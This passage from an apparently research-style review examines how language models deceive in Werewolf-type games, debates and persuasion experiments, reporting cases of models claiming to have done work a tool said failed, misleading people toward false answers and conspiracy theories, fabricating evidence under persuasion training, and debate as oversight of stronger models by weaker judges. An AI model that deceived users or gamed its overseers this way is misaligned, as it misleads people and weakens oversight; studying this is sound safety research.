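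This increase was larger for models with better scores on two reasoning tests. Four of the six rank correlations were statistically significant, at 0.53 to 0.59. Size alone didn't explain the pattern, since the Gemma 3 models showed no orderly trend from small to large.

A player can adapt to incentives without deceiving often. In the game where deception could help, a player who always lies is easy to beat, because the opponent can assume the opposite of every message. An ideal player would misstate its choice about half the time, and doing so more often would be worse play. The highest rate that Taylor and Bergen observed was roughly half.

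For current models, the link between capability and the frequency of deception depends on the job. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of professional tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same facts, but one added an inducement to deceive: pressure, a reward, weak supervision or a conflict between goals. A model could deceive by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file didn't exist. The table shows how often each model deceived when there was an inducement, in percent.

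| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long-running tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81 | 22 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78 | 44 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 28 | 97 |
| Grok 4.5 | 55 | 40 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46 | 27 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 32 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 68 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 64 | 83 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27 | 11 | 94 |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with scores on a separate capability benchmark for each kind of task. More capable models generally deceived less in tool use but tended to deceive slightly more in coding. In long-running tasks, most rates were too close to 100% to show a pattern.

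At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more than GPT models. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar benchmark scores for long-running work, but GLM deceived about twice as often.

A model's deception rate in one kind of task was a poor predictor of its rate in another. Across the nine models, the rates for tool use and coding correlate at −0.17, although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Researchers therefore can't safely use a deception rate from another benchmark to correct a model's Werewolf record.

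The frontier models in *Four Bridges* also showed no sign that greater capability makes a model more reluctant to deceive. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived in all of their games as the informed player, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the tier below it. Casey and colleagues count some silence as deception, but Fable and Opus mostly went further and proposed the death room to another player.

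A reluctance to deceive among strong models could help explain why Engels and colleagues found that capability helped villagers more than the mafioso. It can't explain the opposite result from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. If the reasoning models in that study were reluctant to deceive, their true advantage as impostors was even larger than their ratings suggest.

### Doesn't a game make lying acceptable?

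Poker players don't think of bluffing as dishonest, because everyone has agreed to rules that allow it. A model could likewise lie freely when playing a werewolf and still refuse to mislead a user. If models treat games this way, they should rarely refuse to deceive other players, and frequent losses in deceptive roles should mostly reflect poor play.

LieCraft provides some support for this. All twelve models chose to defect at least some of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in 24% of missions in the fantasy quest, but in at most 2% in each of the eight stories about topics like hospitals, policing and parenting. The rules were the same, so the more game-like story seems to have made defecting more acceptable.

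An open invitation to deceive can also make a model less willing to do so. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with between one and four inducements to deceive. As the number of inducements rose, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that adding inducements made the deceptive purpose more obvious. The deceptive purpose of a werewolf's instructions is at least as obvious, but the experiment used workplace tasks, which the model may have judged differently from a game.

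A model can also deceive less when the players know that one of them is hiding something. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew the death room, deception fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Werewolf players also know there are deceivers among them. But the informed player in *Four Bridges* can answer a direct question truthfully and still do well, which a werewolf usually can't.

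Tournaments offer little direct evidence on refusals. The Spyfall forfeits came mostly from the weakest model's formatting errors. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model that repeatedly gives an unreadable answer forfeits its turn and the game continues, so a refusal in ordinary prose would look the same as a formatting error. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have released the game logs, with the models' private reasoning where available, so other researchers could count the refusals.

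On this evidence, outright refusal is probably uncommon in games that assign the deceptive role. It is harder to rule out that models play the role half-heartedly, because that wouldn't be recorded as a forfeit.

### Telling refusal from failure

Comparing a model's forfeits across roles can help show whether it is refusing to deceive or just making errors. Some models make many errors even when there is nothing to object to. In Game Arena's chess games, the best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game after illegal or unreadable moves, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. A model that forfeits often as both werewolf and villager probably has trouble with the format, while one that forfeits mainly as a werewolf is more likely to be refusing.

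Researchers can also score the games in which a model tried to deceive separately, much as Heitkoetter and colleagues did with explanations. If they know how often the model tried and how often it won without trying, they can rearrange the earlier formula to find its skill:

s = (W − (1 − a) × h) / a.

For the stronger model in the earlier example, this gives (35% − 5%)/0.5 = 60%, its true success rate. But the result will be too high if the model tries only in easy games. A better design would ask each model to pick a role, then assign roles at random. Comparing the model's results in deceptive roles it had picked with its results in those it hadn't would give an estimate of how much reluctance lowers its success rate.

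A model can confess out of confusion as well as honesty. Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with LieCraft, and that some blurted out "I AM A DEFECTOR!" Private reasoning can help distinguish failure, where a model plans a lie and then gives itself away, from refusal, where it decides not to lie. But a model may write differently when it knows that someone is recording its reasoning, which is partly why Casey and colleagues left private thoughts out of their classification.

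Researchers could test whether a model is holding back by changing only how clearly the prompt permits deception. Taylor and Bergen did something similar when they added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt. GPT-4 stopped deceiving entirely, while Llama 3 70B continued at a fairly high rate. A Werewolf study could do the reverse and tell models that everyone has agreed to lying as part of the game. If a model then won many more games as a werewolf but no more as a villager, it had probably been holding back.

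## What happens when both sides do the same task, as in debate?

In Mini-Mafia, the mafioso and the detective have nearly the same job, since each tries to convince the villager that the other is lying. Debate experiments remove the remaining differences. Researchers give two models the same question, assign one the right answer and the other a wrong one, and have both argue in front of a judge, who picks an answer. The debaters have the same information and word limit. The researchers can then swap the answers and run the debate again, so each model argues both sides.

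Debate compares deceiving a judge with telling the judge the truth. It is the judge who has to detect lies, so a model's record as a debater measures how well it gets truths and falsehoods believed, but not how well it catches liars. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do, and hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

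### Two ratings for each debater

Much of the later work builds on the design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about a comprehension question for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The judge saw only their arguments and their quotations from the story. Software checked each quotation against the text, and the judge was told to trust only those that matched.

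The tournament had 20 debaters built from four language models. To make a model more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several arguments and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. In some versions, the debater also revised its argument after criticism.

Each debater got an overall Elo rating and two separate ratings: C for when it argued for the correct answer and I for when it argued for the incorrect one. If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the probability that debater 1 wins is

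1/(1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400)).

Models had higher ratings on the correct side, and the gap, C − I, was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. This gap also predicts how often the judge is right when a model debates a copy of itself:

accuracy = 1/(1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400)).

A growing gap should therefore make the judge more accurate, and Khan and colleagues confirmed this on a separate set of questions. With their most persuasive debaters, a model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The accuracies with debate correspond to gaps of about 200 points for the model judge and 345 for the human judges.

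A stronger debater can have a larger gap between its true-side and false-side ratings and still be better than a weaker debater at arguing for falsehoods. Suppose a debater's overall rating is the average of its true-side rating (C) and its false-side rating (I), and the gap widens by 40 points for every 100 points of overall rating. Then each 100-point increase in overall rating raises C by 120 points and I by 80, so models rank in the same order on both sides. Stronger debaters would do worse on the false side only if the gap widened by more than 200 points for every 100 points of overall rating.

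GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive of the four models, and it was also the most accurate of the three that Khan and colleagues compared as judges of the tournament. Skill at persuading and skill at detecting deception may go together, but a comparison of three judges can't establish that. The evidence for the trend in the gap is also weaker than it seems, because the 20 debaters are versions of only four models. Some of the trend may reflect how hard each model tried to persuade rather than how capable it was.

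### When the judge already has an opinion

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the result holds beyond reading comprehension. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, and rated five debaters built from four models. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, and stronger models generally had higher ratings. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew only slightly with strength on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source, and it showed no clear trend on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

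When the judge can answer the question alone, the gap partly measures what the judge knows. Suppose a judge would get 80% of the questions right without help, and the two debaters' arguments cancel out. The correct side would still win 80% of the debates, which looks like a truth advantage of 240 points. Every debater would have the same advantage, so it wouldn't grow with capability. On these questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge that Kenton and colleagues used for the main ratings, was less accurate after a debate than when it answered directly.

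The same problem affects a study of what models believe. Arguing for a false answer isn't lying if the debater thinks it is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore first asked four models for their views on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and then had them argue both for and against those views. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest debater, with a rating of +111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at +13, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. All four had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, but the size of this advantage wasn't clearly related to overall strength.

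Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge tended to share the debaters' views, the debaters would win more often when defending their own beliefs, even if they argued both sides equally well. This explanation fits another result, in which GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed and rated the ones *against* their beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

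The order of the arguments can also sway weak judges. In one set-up in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a Gemma judge started at 77% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 95% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29% when that argument came second. If the correct side had always gone first, this order effect would have looked like a large advantage for truth. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having model judges read every debate in both orders.

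### Persuading people of true and false answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, which showed how people answered without persuasion. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A follow-up study used DeepSeek V3 and a partly different set of questions.

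The table shows the quiz takers' accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the change in accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone, converted to Elo points in the same way as the win rates in Among Us and Spyfall.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for truth | Persuader argues for falsehood | Shift towards truth | Shift towards falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 119 | 113 |
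| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 71 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 89 | 139 |

In percentage points, Claude moved people further towards false answers than towards true ones. But most people already had the right answer, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. In Elo points, Claude's two shifts are almost equal, and so are the human persuaders'. DeepSeek looks better at misleading people, but each of the models' shifts is uncertain by roughly 35 to 55 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. Measured in Elo, arguing for the true answer gave little advantage beyond what people already knew.

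Liu and colleagues also report compliance, which is how often people chose the answer the persuader promoted. Using compliance would give a different result for the same experiment, a truth advantage for Claude of about 90 points. With two options, people who comply with a truthful persuader should be answering correctly, yet when Claude argued for the true answer, compliance was 88.6% and accuracy was 82.4%. On either measure, Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, by about 50 points for true answers and 50 to 75 for false ones.

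Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, removed the imbalance in what people knew by using reasoning questions that people got right only about half the time. In the last conversation of each session, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. In the experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisors, GPT-5 changed people's minds 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisors. GPT-5 did better on both sides, and its lead was larger on the false side, although chance could explain the difference between the two leads.

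Jones and colleagues then combined four experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Arguing for the truth gave the models an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the 17-point advantage arose because people who were confidently right were hard to mislead. When the model only stated an answer, without conversation, it made no difference whether the answer was true. For the truth to have an advantage, people seem to need both some knowledge of the subject and an argument to test that knowledge against.

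This could explain why *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent truth advantage across several frontier models. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. On average, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

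### Does the truth help stronger models more?

The effect of persuasiveness on the judge's accuracy seems to depend on whether an opponent argues back. Khan and colleagues also tested lone "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. With the same stories and kinds of model, the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out weak at defending false answers, so selecting their most persuasive arguments improves the false side more. In a debate, however, the opponent can point out what a persuasive false argument leaves out.

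Training experiments also suggest that an opponent helps the judge stay accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's accuracy stayed high when models were trained by debating each other, but collapsed under a one-sided method. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model rewarded simply for persuading made up evidence and became worse at recognising its own fabrications as false. So training a model to deceive can weaken its ability to detect falsehoods, at least its own.

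The pattern is similar without training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate claims. GPT-4.5's claims were less accurate than those of GPT-3.5, a much older model. The study didn't compare true and false sides, but it gives little reason to expect models that persuade without an opponent to become more truthful as they improve.

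For newer models, there is better evidence about whether debate helps judges than about how each model performs on each side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic decide whether to agree. The judge could see the whole problem. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three successful pairings were the most capable, but this design doesn't measure how well any model argues for a falsehood.

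There is good evidence that models that argue well for the truth also argue well for falsehoods. The evidence that arguing for the truth helps strong models more than weak ones comes mainly from debates about texts the judge can't see, with quotations that are verified. When a persuader has no opponent, greater skill seems to leave the truth's advantage unchanged or shrink it.

### Why the advantage belongs to the task

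A model that does better on the true side isn't necessarily a specialist in honesty, because every other model may do better there too. We can split its two ratings into parts:

- C = s + (T + d)/2
- I = s − (T + d)/2

Here s is how persuasive the model is on either side, T is the average truth advantage across all models, and d is how far the model's own advantage differs from that average. Only d could reflect role-specific skill. T raises every model's true-side rating by the same amount, so it can't change how the models rank or how strongly their two ratings correlate.

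Changing the task can change T even when the model stays the same. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them, so the advantage grew from about one point to more than six. The question matters too. Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine, and GPT-4.5 gave up 54% of the time when it had to argue for day five. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever gave up.

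*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also shows, in theory, that the truth's advantage depends on the kind of argument a question allows. It covers a form of debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. If training succeeds, the first model gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. But this holds only if no claim depends on a small set of evidence and the first model makes only claims whose answers it knows.

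The choice of game also affects how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. Engels and colleagues measured how ability scales with general capability in both Mafia and debate. They estimated that when the overseen model was 400 points stronger in general capability than its overseer, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 13.5% in Mafia.

Part of the gap can still come from the model. In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, models abandoned their assigned position in 8% of conversations when arguing the false side, but in only one of 1,467 when arguing the true side. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations, though its question set left out the worst cases. Excluding the concessions from the combined analysis shrank the models' truth advantage by about a fifth. A reluctance to argue for falsehoods would also increase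 the truth advantage, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

### Assigned sides and short exchanges

Assigning positions makes the comparison fair, but it also creates false arguments that no model would choose to make. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given. In these cases, consultants arguing without an opponent convinced the judge about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Judges rejected wrong answers more often when an opponent argued against them. These wrong answers were honest mistakes, probably on harder questions, so the results measure how well a model convinces a judge of its own errors rather than how well it lies.

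The exchanges were also short. Kenton and colleagues based their ratings on opening arguments alone, and conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments lasted at most five minutes. More rounds of the same debate might not matter much, since neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds helped the judge. Repeated dealings with the same persuader may matter more. Over ten questions, people's compliance with Claude's false answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no reliable fall for its true ones. A debate about a single question also doesn't test whether a model can keep one story consistent while other players compare it with what they have seen, as a werewolf must for a whole game.

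## Is there one ability behind both roles?

When a study includes both weak and strong models, those that win as werewolves usually win as villagers too. Something must be helping them in both roles, but it needn't be skill at deception. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions about other games and about training.

### Four candidates

The shared ability may be basic competence at playing the game. A model that forgets who has died, or replies in a format the game can't read, will lose in either role. If this explains the correlation between roles, the correlation should be strong among weak models and fade once every model can follow a long game. The Spyfall results offer some support, since the correlation weakened without Llama 3.1 8B, but too few models remained to be sure.

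Reasoning about what other players know would also help in both roles. A werewolf has to work out which lies the villagers can check, and a villager has to consider what a werewolf would do in each player's position. If this is the shared ability, the correlation should still hold among strong models, and practice in one role should help in the other. In SOCIALGYM, the test of understanding other people's beliefs predicted ratings slightly better than the test of general knowledge, but ten models are too few to show which test is the better predictor.

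Persuasive speech should help some roles much more than others. Suppose the village would otherwise vote out a werewolf with probability b. A speaker has a chance Δ of swinging the vote to a player of their choice, who is a werewolf with probability q. The speaker then changes the chance of voting out a werewolf by

Δ(q − b).

With b = 0.4 and Δ = 0.2, a seer who has found a werewolf (q = 1) adds 12 points to the village's chance, and a werewolf who accuses an innocent player (q = 0) subtracts 8. An ordinary villager whose suspicions are right half the time adds 2, and one who is right 30% of the time lowers it. So if the roles share persuasion, a model's record as a werewolf should resemble its record as a seer or detective more than its record as an ordinary villager. The results for Mini-Mafia's ten models fit this prediction, since skill at deceiving correlated more strongly with skill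 at disclosing than with skill at detecting, but chance could easily explain the difference.

General capability could also produce the correlation without any shared skill. Larger models trained on more data get better at most things, so the skills behind the two roles could be separate and still improve together. A correlation between roles can't distinguish this from a shared skill, but an experiment can, by improving one skill and measuring whether the other improves too.

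### Werewolf compared with chess and poker

Game Arena allows a rough comparison, because the same eight models played Werewolf, chess and two-player poker. Chess has no hidden information, while poker has hidden cards and bluffing. Neither involves conversation. If reasoning about other players' knowledge drives success in Werewolf, the Werewolf ranking should be closer to the poker ranking than to the chess ranking. The table ranks the models by the ratings Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report.

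| Model | Werewolf | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 6 | 8 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it equals

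1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

For Werewolf and chess, the squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/504 = 0.62. For Werewolf and poker they add up to 66, which gives 0.21.

Werewolf therefore looks more like chess, which has no bluffing, than like poker. But with only eight models, both correlations are imprecise, with 95% intervals from about −0.15 to 0.92 for chess and from −0.58 to 0.80 for poker. The comparison also reverses without the two Gemini models, which lead both Werewolf and chess. Among the other six, Werewolf correlates at 0.09 with chess and 0.66 with poker. Swapping Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning in the Werewolf ranking, where their ratings are almost the same, raises the poker correlation for all eight models from 0.21 to 0.33.

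Gemini 3 Pro's poor poker results may also reflect overcautious play more than an inability to reason about hidden cards. When it had posted the larger forced bet and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time. GPT-5.2, which won the most, folded 8% of the time in the same situation.

The chess and poker rankings are almost uncorrelated (0.02), which counts against the idea that general capability decides all three games, at least among models this close in strength. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was among the weakest at chess but did fairly well at poker and Werewolf. However, the Werewolf ratings combine every role, so even a clear correlation with chess or poker wouldn't show what links a model's record as a werewolf to its record as a villager.

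### General ability in benchmarks and in people

General ability explains much of the variation in models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single dimension captured about 80% of the variation across standard tests. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) identified three factors instead: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies mixed very small models with large ones, which makes a general factor look bigger. A factor that strong would probably produce a sizeable correlation between performance in honest and deceptive roles in any wide pool of models, even if the roles had nothing else in common.

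Psychologists have asked whether good liars are also good at detecting lies. In *You can't kid a kidder* (2012), Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird had volunteers compete in groups, sometimes lying and sometimes telling the truth while the others judged them. People who were better at detecting lies also told lies that were harder to distinguish from the truth. Neither skill was related to the study's measures of intelligence or emotional ability. Members of the same research group found the link again in 2015, although a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

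If this is right, people have an ability that serves both lying and lie detection and is separate from general intelligence. The same may not be true of models, because differences in basic competence probably explain much of the correlation among them. Such differences are unlikely to explain the correlation among people, since nearly every adult can follow the rules of a party game.

### Does better talk win games?

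Some early evidence suggested that strong models won as deceivers because they talked better. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had models play a text game in which people locked in a house search for a key while one of them, the killer, murders the others. After a murder, the survivors each make a statement and vote on whom to banish. O'Gara tested two small GPT-3 models (Ada and Curie), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had each model play the killer against innocents played by each model. In 18 of 24 comparisons between two killer models, the innocents banished the more advanced one less often.

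This result mostly reflects the gap between GPT-3 models and newer ones. The newer model did better in all 16 comparisons across that gap, but the more advanced model did better in only 2 of the other 8.

The advantage didn't seem to come from killing more carefully. More advanced killers committed about as many murders per game (1.40 vs. 1.38), and about a fifth of each group's murders had a witness. The difference was clearest in the votes of players who hadn't seen the murder and had to rely on the discussion. In 19 of 24 comparisons, these players voted for the more advanced killer less often.

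O'Gara also ran games without discussion, with the same model playing every role. The innocents banished the killer in 32% of GPT-3.5's games and 33% of Curie's. With discussion, they did so in 43% and 55%. This fits the idea that GPT-3.5 was better at persuading the others not to banish it, but with 100 games per setting, the 12-point gap could be chance. More advanced killers also waited longer before their first murder and let more innocents escape, so the killers' actions differed too.

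O'Gara presents the result as evidence that deception improves with capability, but the same experiment shows a gain of similar size on the honest side. Averaged over opponents, the innocents banished the killer in 30% of games when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played that role, and in 57% when a GPT-3 model did. As innocents, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 banished the killer in about 55% of games, compared with 32% for the GPT-3 models. On an Elo scale, the newer models were ahead by about 200 points as killers and 165 as innocents.

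Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found little benefit from deceptive speech. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players. They then used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into falsehoods, omissions, and vague or evasive remarks. About 91% were vague or evasive, and 2% were outright falsehoods. None of the three types predicted which side won.

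This isn't strong evidence against O'Gara's explanation. Llama 3.2 played every role, so the experiment couldn't compare better and worse liars. It measured how much the impostors deceived, not how well. Evasive speech was also more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), probably because suspicion prompts evasion and longer games give everyone more chances to speak. Evasion could therefore look ineffective even if it helped the impostors.

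In Minecraft, Ahn and colleagues found a weak positive relationship between lying and winning. The number of false claims the impostors made in a match correlated with winning at 0.16 in their 192-match experiment and at 0.12 in 576 tournament matches. Pursuing, killing and fleeing had stronger correlations, at 0.29 in the experiment and 0.21 in the tournament, partly because killing crewmates is the impostors' main way to win.

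Forceful talk may even be a disadvantage in both roles. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, used a questionnaire to score whether models tend to persuade others or go along with them. In Werewolf games with random roles, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of the time and the more persuasive ones 40% to 51%, over 72 games each. They then tested six line-ups with fixed roles, for 20 games each. Werewolves did best, winning 45% of games, in the two line-ups where compliant models played them, and worst, winning 10%, in the two where persuasive models did.

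The paper concludes that a compliant style helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves hide. But a few models could be responsible for the pattern in the fixed line-ups. Matching the accuracy figures for each company with those for each role shows that OpenAI models were the werewolves in both 10% line-ups, so those models may just be poor werewolves. The most compliant pair, from Zhipu and ByteDance, won 45% of games as werewolves in one line-up and 20% in another.

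### Changing the prompt

If one ability serves both roles, improving it should help in both. The cheapest way to attempt this is to change the prompt.

In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) added two steps to a Werewolf player's reasoning. The player first rates how likely every other player is to hold each role, then chooses whether to support likely allies or attack likely opponents. Werewolves did best with this method on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Villagers also did best with it on GPT-4o-mini, but on Gemini they did best with the original prompt.

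With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tested each step separately. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Prompt | Villagers | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 |
| Role estimation only | 45 | 57 |
| Choice of strategy only | 80 | 52 |
| Both | 73 | 60 |

Estimating roles seems to have helped werewolves and hurt villagers. That would make sense, because a werewolf already knows its partner and can concentrate on finding the seer, while a villager's estimates may be little better than guesses. On average, other players gave a werewolf's true role only about 30% of the weight in their ratings. A villager who knew only that 2 of the 7 other players were werewolves would give it about 29%.

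However, each win rate comes from only 30 matches, so chance could shift the difference between two of them by about 25 percentage points either way. The study gives a reason to suspect that the same aid can help one side and hurt the other, but it is far too small to establish this.

Nakamori and colleagues also tried Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but neither could play the game properly. Llama 3.3 had played adequately as an impostor in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, so even the basic ability to play depends partly on the harness.

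*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separated detection from persuasion more cleanly, although only on the village side of Werewolf. The researchers prompted five small models to track hidden roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. Tracking roles raised the win rate for all five. Planning influence alone had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, although the two prompts together raised it to 34%.

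Qwen3-4B's results match what the formula for persuasion would predict. A villager who becomes more persuasive without knowing whom to accuse can make the village's votes worse. A werewolf doesn't have this problem, since it knows who the werewolves are. Persuasion could therefore help in both roles and still produce only a weak correlation between performance in the two, because villagers benefit from it only if they can also detect werewolves.

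### Training in one role

Training can change a model more deeply than a prompt can. The reasoning models in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's study had a clear advantage only as impostors, so training may be able to improve a model's play in one role alone. But those models differed from the others in many ways, so comparing the same model before and after training is a better test.

*AgentJet* (2026), a paper on training software, includes several such comparisons in nine-player Werewolf. Small Qwen models trained in some seats, and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters played the rest. Training rewarded only winning and slightly penalized illegal actions. The last column converts the change in win rate to Elo points.

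| Seats in training | Model size | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three werewolves | 7 billion | 23.0% | 47.2% | 190 |
| Three werewolves | 14 billion | 40.9% | 64.7% | 169 |
| Seer | 14 billion | 38.5% | 46.5% | 57 |
| Witch | 14 billion | 38.8% | 38.9% | 1 |
| Hunter | 14 billion | 31.9% | 34.5% | 20 |
| Seer, witch and hunter | 14 billion | 22.9% | 35.9% | 110 |
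| All six on the village side | 14 billion | 23.9% | 41.6% | 142 |

(The witch has one potion that heals and one that kills, and the hunter can shoot someone when dying.)

*AgentJet* concludes that werewolves are easier to train. For whole teams using models of the same size, the difference is modest, at 169 Elo points compared with 142. The gains for single honest roles are small partly because one player in six has limited influence on the village's result.

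Some of what the werewolves learned looks specific to the role. Before training, a werewolf tended to confess once the village had voted it out. After training, it kept up its cover, a habit that protected its partners but would be no use to a villager.

Experience may carry over between village roles. When two models each kept the same village roles throughout training, their side won 30.5% of games, compared with 37.0% when the roles were shuffled between them. *AgentJet* attributes the difference to a better understanding of teammates' positions. However, the comparison involves only honest roles, and the two set-ups started at slightly different levels.

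In Avalon, playing a deceptive role well can depend mainly on detecting another player's role. As in Resistance, hidden evil players try to sabotage the good players' missions. Merlin, a good player, knows who most of the evil players are. Even if the missions succeed, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. Zhang and colleagues trained a model in one Avalon role at a time, rewarding it only for winning. Of four roles, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. In that role, the model learned to say very little during the missions and focus on the final guess. Training in a deceptive role had apparently improved detection, but the Assassin's games don't show whether that improvement would help a villager.

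Five small models were also trained on detection and persuasion separately. DeepSeek-7B improved least at identifying werewolves from a transcript, from 29% to 38%, but most at steering votes away from a werewolf. If both skills depended on one ability, we might expect models that learn one skill easily to learn the other easily too. But these results can't settle whether they do, because there were only five models and some had more room to improve than others.

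Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two sides more directly. They trained small models to play a simple version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. As well as rewarding wins, they trained crewmates to "listen" by predicting the impostor's identity after each message. To train speaking, they added up the probabilities that the living crewmates gave to the true impostor and called the total B. After each message, the speaker's reward was

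B after the message − B before the message.

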